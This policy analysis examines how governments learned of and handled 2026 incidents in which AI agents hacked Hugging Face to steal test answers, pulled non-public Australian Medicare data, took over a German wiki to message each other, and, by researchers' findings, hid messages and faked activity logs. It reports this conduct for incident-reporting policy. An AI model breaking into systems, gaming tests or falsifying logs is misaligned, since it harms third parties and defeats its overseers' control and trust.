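In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had entered a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data.

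Neither incident did much measurable damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI told the Australians it had found no evidence that its agent accessed patient records or personal information.

The Medicare case is the clearer example of a cross-border incident because the website belonged to a foreign government. Hugging Face is an American company, though it has users all over the world.

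### Who told which government?

Fortune (2026) dates the Hugging Face intrusion to 9–13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI publicly identified them as its own on 21 July. Tom's Hardware cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes a European Commission official as saying the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic had both privately informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. It is unclear whether the companies were legally required to do so or were just cooperating. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

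American officials sought information over the following weeks. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. On 31 July the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. OpenAI (2026) did not mention notifying any government in its public account, although it had evidently told the Commission.

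Australia waited much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament:

- **19 June:** The agent fails to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then enters the Medicare website.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the incident during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
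- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare.
- **11 September:** The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the website has a security weakness.
- **Nine days after the email:** The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out.

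OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, including about four weeks after it had recorded the incident. But nine days is a long time for a warning to pass between parts of a government, especially if an agent is still active.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed with the slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. The published accounts of the two incidents mention no other involvement by an international body. The AI summits have no permanent staff, so they could hardly have passed on a warning.

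### Noticing an incident and deciding whether it counts

For a response to work, someone has to detect the incident, classify it, notify the people at risk, verify what happened, contain the damage and review what went wrong.

Detection depends mostly on the developer and the victim. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the House letter cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week. Services Australia seems to have learned of its intruder from OpenAI's email. OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, making roughly 18,000 posts and using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered the takeover.

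Government institutes test some models before release, but they do not routinely watch what agents do inside a company during training and testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that transparency laws should therefore cover unreleased models. A developer's internal models are often more capable than its public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

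Once someone notices an event, officials need to know whether it counts as an incident. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The World Internet Conference defines an incident similarly and gives examples such as physical injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and lost property.

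EU law has a narrower category, the "serious incident", which includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) aimed to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible. That guidance covers high-risk uses of AI, but not the separate duty to report incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models.

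These definitions are all based on harm, so the Medicare breach is hard to classify. The agent took non-public data, so an official could argue that it harmed someone's rights or property, but the OECD's term "hazard" may fit better. An agent that escaped its developer's controls and damaged nothing would also be a hazard, although other governments would want to hear about such a near miss.

American state laws have the same problem. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the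 Hugging Face intrusion arguably did not qualify, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

California's emergency office reached a similar conclusion. One of its deputy directors told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to argue, but they do not establish a higher risk of catastrophe, the condition Arnold and Llerena thought was hardest to meet. By the time the findings came out, California's 15-day reporting period would have passed. The state expected companies to report only after someone had established the facts that a report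 is supposed to reveal.

### Getting a warning to the right people

A reporting deadline applies only if the event falls under the law in the first place.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Would it cover the Hugging Face intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for cybersecurity breaches; fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Doubtful for the unreleased model |
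| California's SB 53 | Usually 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities | No, according to the state's emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, from January 2027 | State authorities | Not in force at the time; same definition as California's |
| Australia | No AI-specific deadline yet | No designated recipient yet | No |

The Next Web points out that the EU's duty applies only once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion as an internal prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was already offering it to customers, so the company could not claim that the whole incident fell outside the duty.

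OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about the German wiki, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when. The date matters because EU law requires developers to report "without undue delay". The Commission has tried to make reporting less threatening. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report. That should reduce legal worries, though a company may still fear the publicity.

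Even a prompt report to one authority, such as California's, may never reach another country. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with non-EU countries that have a confidentiality agreement with them. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this route. But the article permits sharing without requiring it, and a country without an agreement might hear nothing about an incident.

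OpenAI said that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended AI behaviour, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. The company has promised a disclosure framework, but if the framework covers only events that cause damage, it will leave out cases like the German wiki.

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a binding treaty that requires a country where a nuclear accident happens to notify any other country the accident might affect. An AI version would also need a list of people to call. If OpenAI had been able to reach an official in Canberra at any hour, its warning would not have sat in a public inbox for a day and a half. A contact list would be cheap, and governments could agree on one without settling how dangerous a model has to be before they regulate it.

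### Verifying, containing and reviewing

Services Australia could confirm the weakness in its own website, but OpenAI held the records of what its agent had done. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Australia needed to check the company's claim that the agent had left personal information alone, but would have struggled to do so fully without the company's help.

METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face case more closely, under conditions set by OpenAI. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Their report is therefore much better evidence of the agents' behaviour than of OpenAI's conduct.

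The European Commission can demand access to models on the EU market, but most other governments depend on the developer's cooperation. After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. That was sensible containment, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the model would do it again.

Hugging Face stopped the American models' attack on its systems. According to Tom's Hardware, it did so two days after detecting the intruder, with help from a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. According to the House letter, safeguards against misuse can also stop defenders from using AI models for security and forensic work. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence.

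Affected governments can secure their own systems, but usually only the developer can switch off its agents. If someone runs an agent on published weights, even the developer cannot switch it off. Governments would then have to find the operator or the machines running it, which might be in a third country.

The Australian government commissioned its review in September and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for "misaligned behaviour". Such a requirement could cover an agent that escapes its controls but does no harm, which California's definition may not cover. The government is also weighing a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents, and ABC News' *Australia to launch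 AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it plans to create a regulator.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, also dealt with the government's part in the delay. It has sections on how officials escalate a warning and how agencies share information. Other countries could learn from these sections without suffering a breach themselves.

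A country that reviews an AI incident cannot make a foreign government take part. When an airliner crashes, the country where it crashed normally leads the investigation, and the country where the aircraft was built has a right to join. There is no equivalent rule for AI incidents, so Australia's officials had to work out with the developer what had happened, and the American government had no formal role.

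### How prepared are governments?

Most governments have not prepared well for AI incidents, according to the World Internet Conference's November 2026 study of 24 countries. The researchers used public information to rate each country on 22 indicators in six areas, including institutions, safety testing and accountability. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The researchers also found especially clear gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents, and cross-border exercises and exchange of risk information.

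Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the study. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions. The contributors also included Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and the French safety organisation SaferAI. China has its own interests in how the world governs AI, but the finding about incident reporting reflects poorly on governments in general, and the events of 2026 support it.

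The researchers warn against treating their results as a ranking or applying them to countries outside the sample. Because they relied on public information, they may also have underestimated how prepared allies are, since allies may warn each other through intelligence channels that outsiders cannot see. They may have overestimated the preparedness of countries with a published reporting rule, because an incident can fall outside the rule's definition, as happened in California. The researchers stopped collecting data on 31 August, before Australia knew about the Medicare breach and before the United States and China agreed on their channel. They also left out military AI.

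### What the United States and China agreed

In Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then announced that the dialogue existed and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

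Relations were poor at the time. On 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless.

The United States and China announced the channel on 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington, but described it differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's one-page statement described a communication mechanism for incidents related to artificial intelligence, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety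 channel* (ABC News, 2026).

Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the difference in wording is probably harmless. But researchers normally use the word for AI far more capable than any human, and if American officials ever read the agreement that way, it would cover nothing that happened in the summer of 2026. Bessent's phrase about national security would also limit the channel, which might then cover an attack on a power grid but not a break-in at a health statistics website.

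In September, neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries would benefit from named points of contact, a protocol for classifying incidents and procedures for urgent communication. These measures would settle who answers a call and when a country has to make one.

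The US and Chinese governments scheduled an AI dialogue for November, when Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether the talks settled the channel's staffing or thresholds.

The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If an AI system caused a military incident, officials would need to know which channel to use.

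### Is it like a Cold War hotline?

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a text link despite its nickname. The superpowers set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how dangerous slow messages could be. It was meant to let leaders explain themselves before the other side acted on a mistaken guess.

An AI channel could do the same. Suppose the Medicare agent had entered a Chinese health ministry's computers instead. Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American company's systems and suspected espionage. If American officials could quickly explain that a commercial research agent had gone astray and send evidence, they might prevent retaliation.

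But governments would have to know about an incident first. During the Cold War each government controlled its own missiles, whereas private companies run most frontier AI agents. If Beijing had called Washington on the first day of the July attack, American officials probably could not have given a useful answer, because OpenAI had not noticed the attack. In the Medicare case the company took almost two months to record the intrusion. Lim and Kok consider the lack of a role for companies a key omission. The channel can work only as fast as developers report incidents to their own governments, and the United States has no general federal law requiring them to do so.

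The two countries also have a poor record of answering each other's calls, and a better line does not help if one side does not want to talk. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from the US defence secretary.

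Governments might have reasons not to talk to each other about an AI incident. A government that reports an escaped agent reveals something about how capable its country's models are, and may invite demands to restrict them. American officials who have accused Chinese companies of theft may doubt China's explanations, and Chinese officials may suspect that what the US calls an accident was deliberate.

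Sun thinks the channel could work without much trust because it rests on vulnerabilities both countries share. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considers it an achievable way to build confidence but questions whether the two sides will use it effectively. Both views are reasonable. The channel would cost little, and preventing even one mistaken retaliation would justify it. But an agreement to talk protects much less than a tested procedure, and the governments could test the channel by running an exercise with an invented incident.

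### What about everyone else?

Neither government's announcement, as reported, provides for warning other countries. The channel would not have helped Australia in June, when an American company's agent entered an Australian system, or Germany, when agents took over the wiki. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so officials in Washington and Beijing could often know about a danger before the countries it threatens. They might also have reason to keep it quiet while they negotiate.

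Britain's brief loss of early access to American models suggests that American allies cannot count on a private warning. After the July disclosures, Britain's data protection regulator told Reuters that it was "aware of recent hacking incidents" and was monitoring developments, according to Muvija M. Britain's AI minister also said the government would consider regulation if voluntary pre-release testing no longer protected the public.

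The World Internet Conference proposes coordinated incident reporting and joint responses, so that one country's findings can help protect others. The United States and China could agree to pass on urgent warnings with confidential details removed. An affected country needs to know which systems are at risk and how to protect them, but not how the developer built the model.

Other governments can also require developers to warn them directly, as Australia is considering. They would then not have to rely on the US or Chinese government for warnings. However, small countries have less leverage over developers, and developers cannot report an agent they have not noticed.
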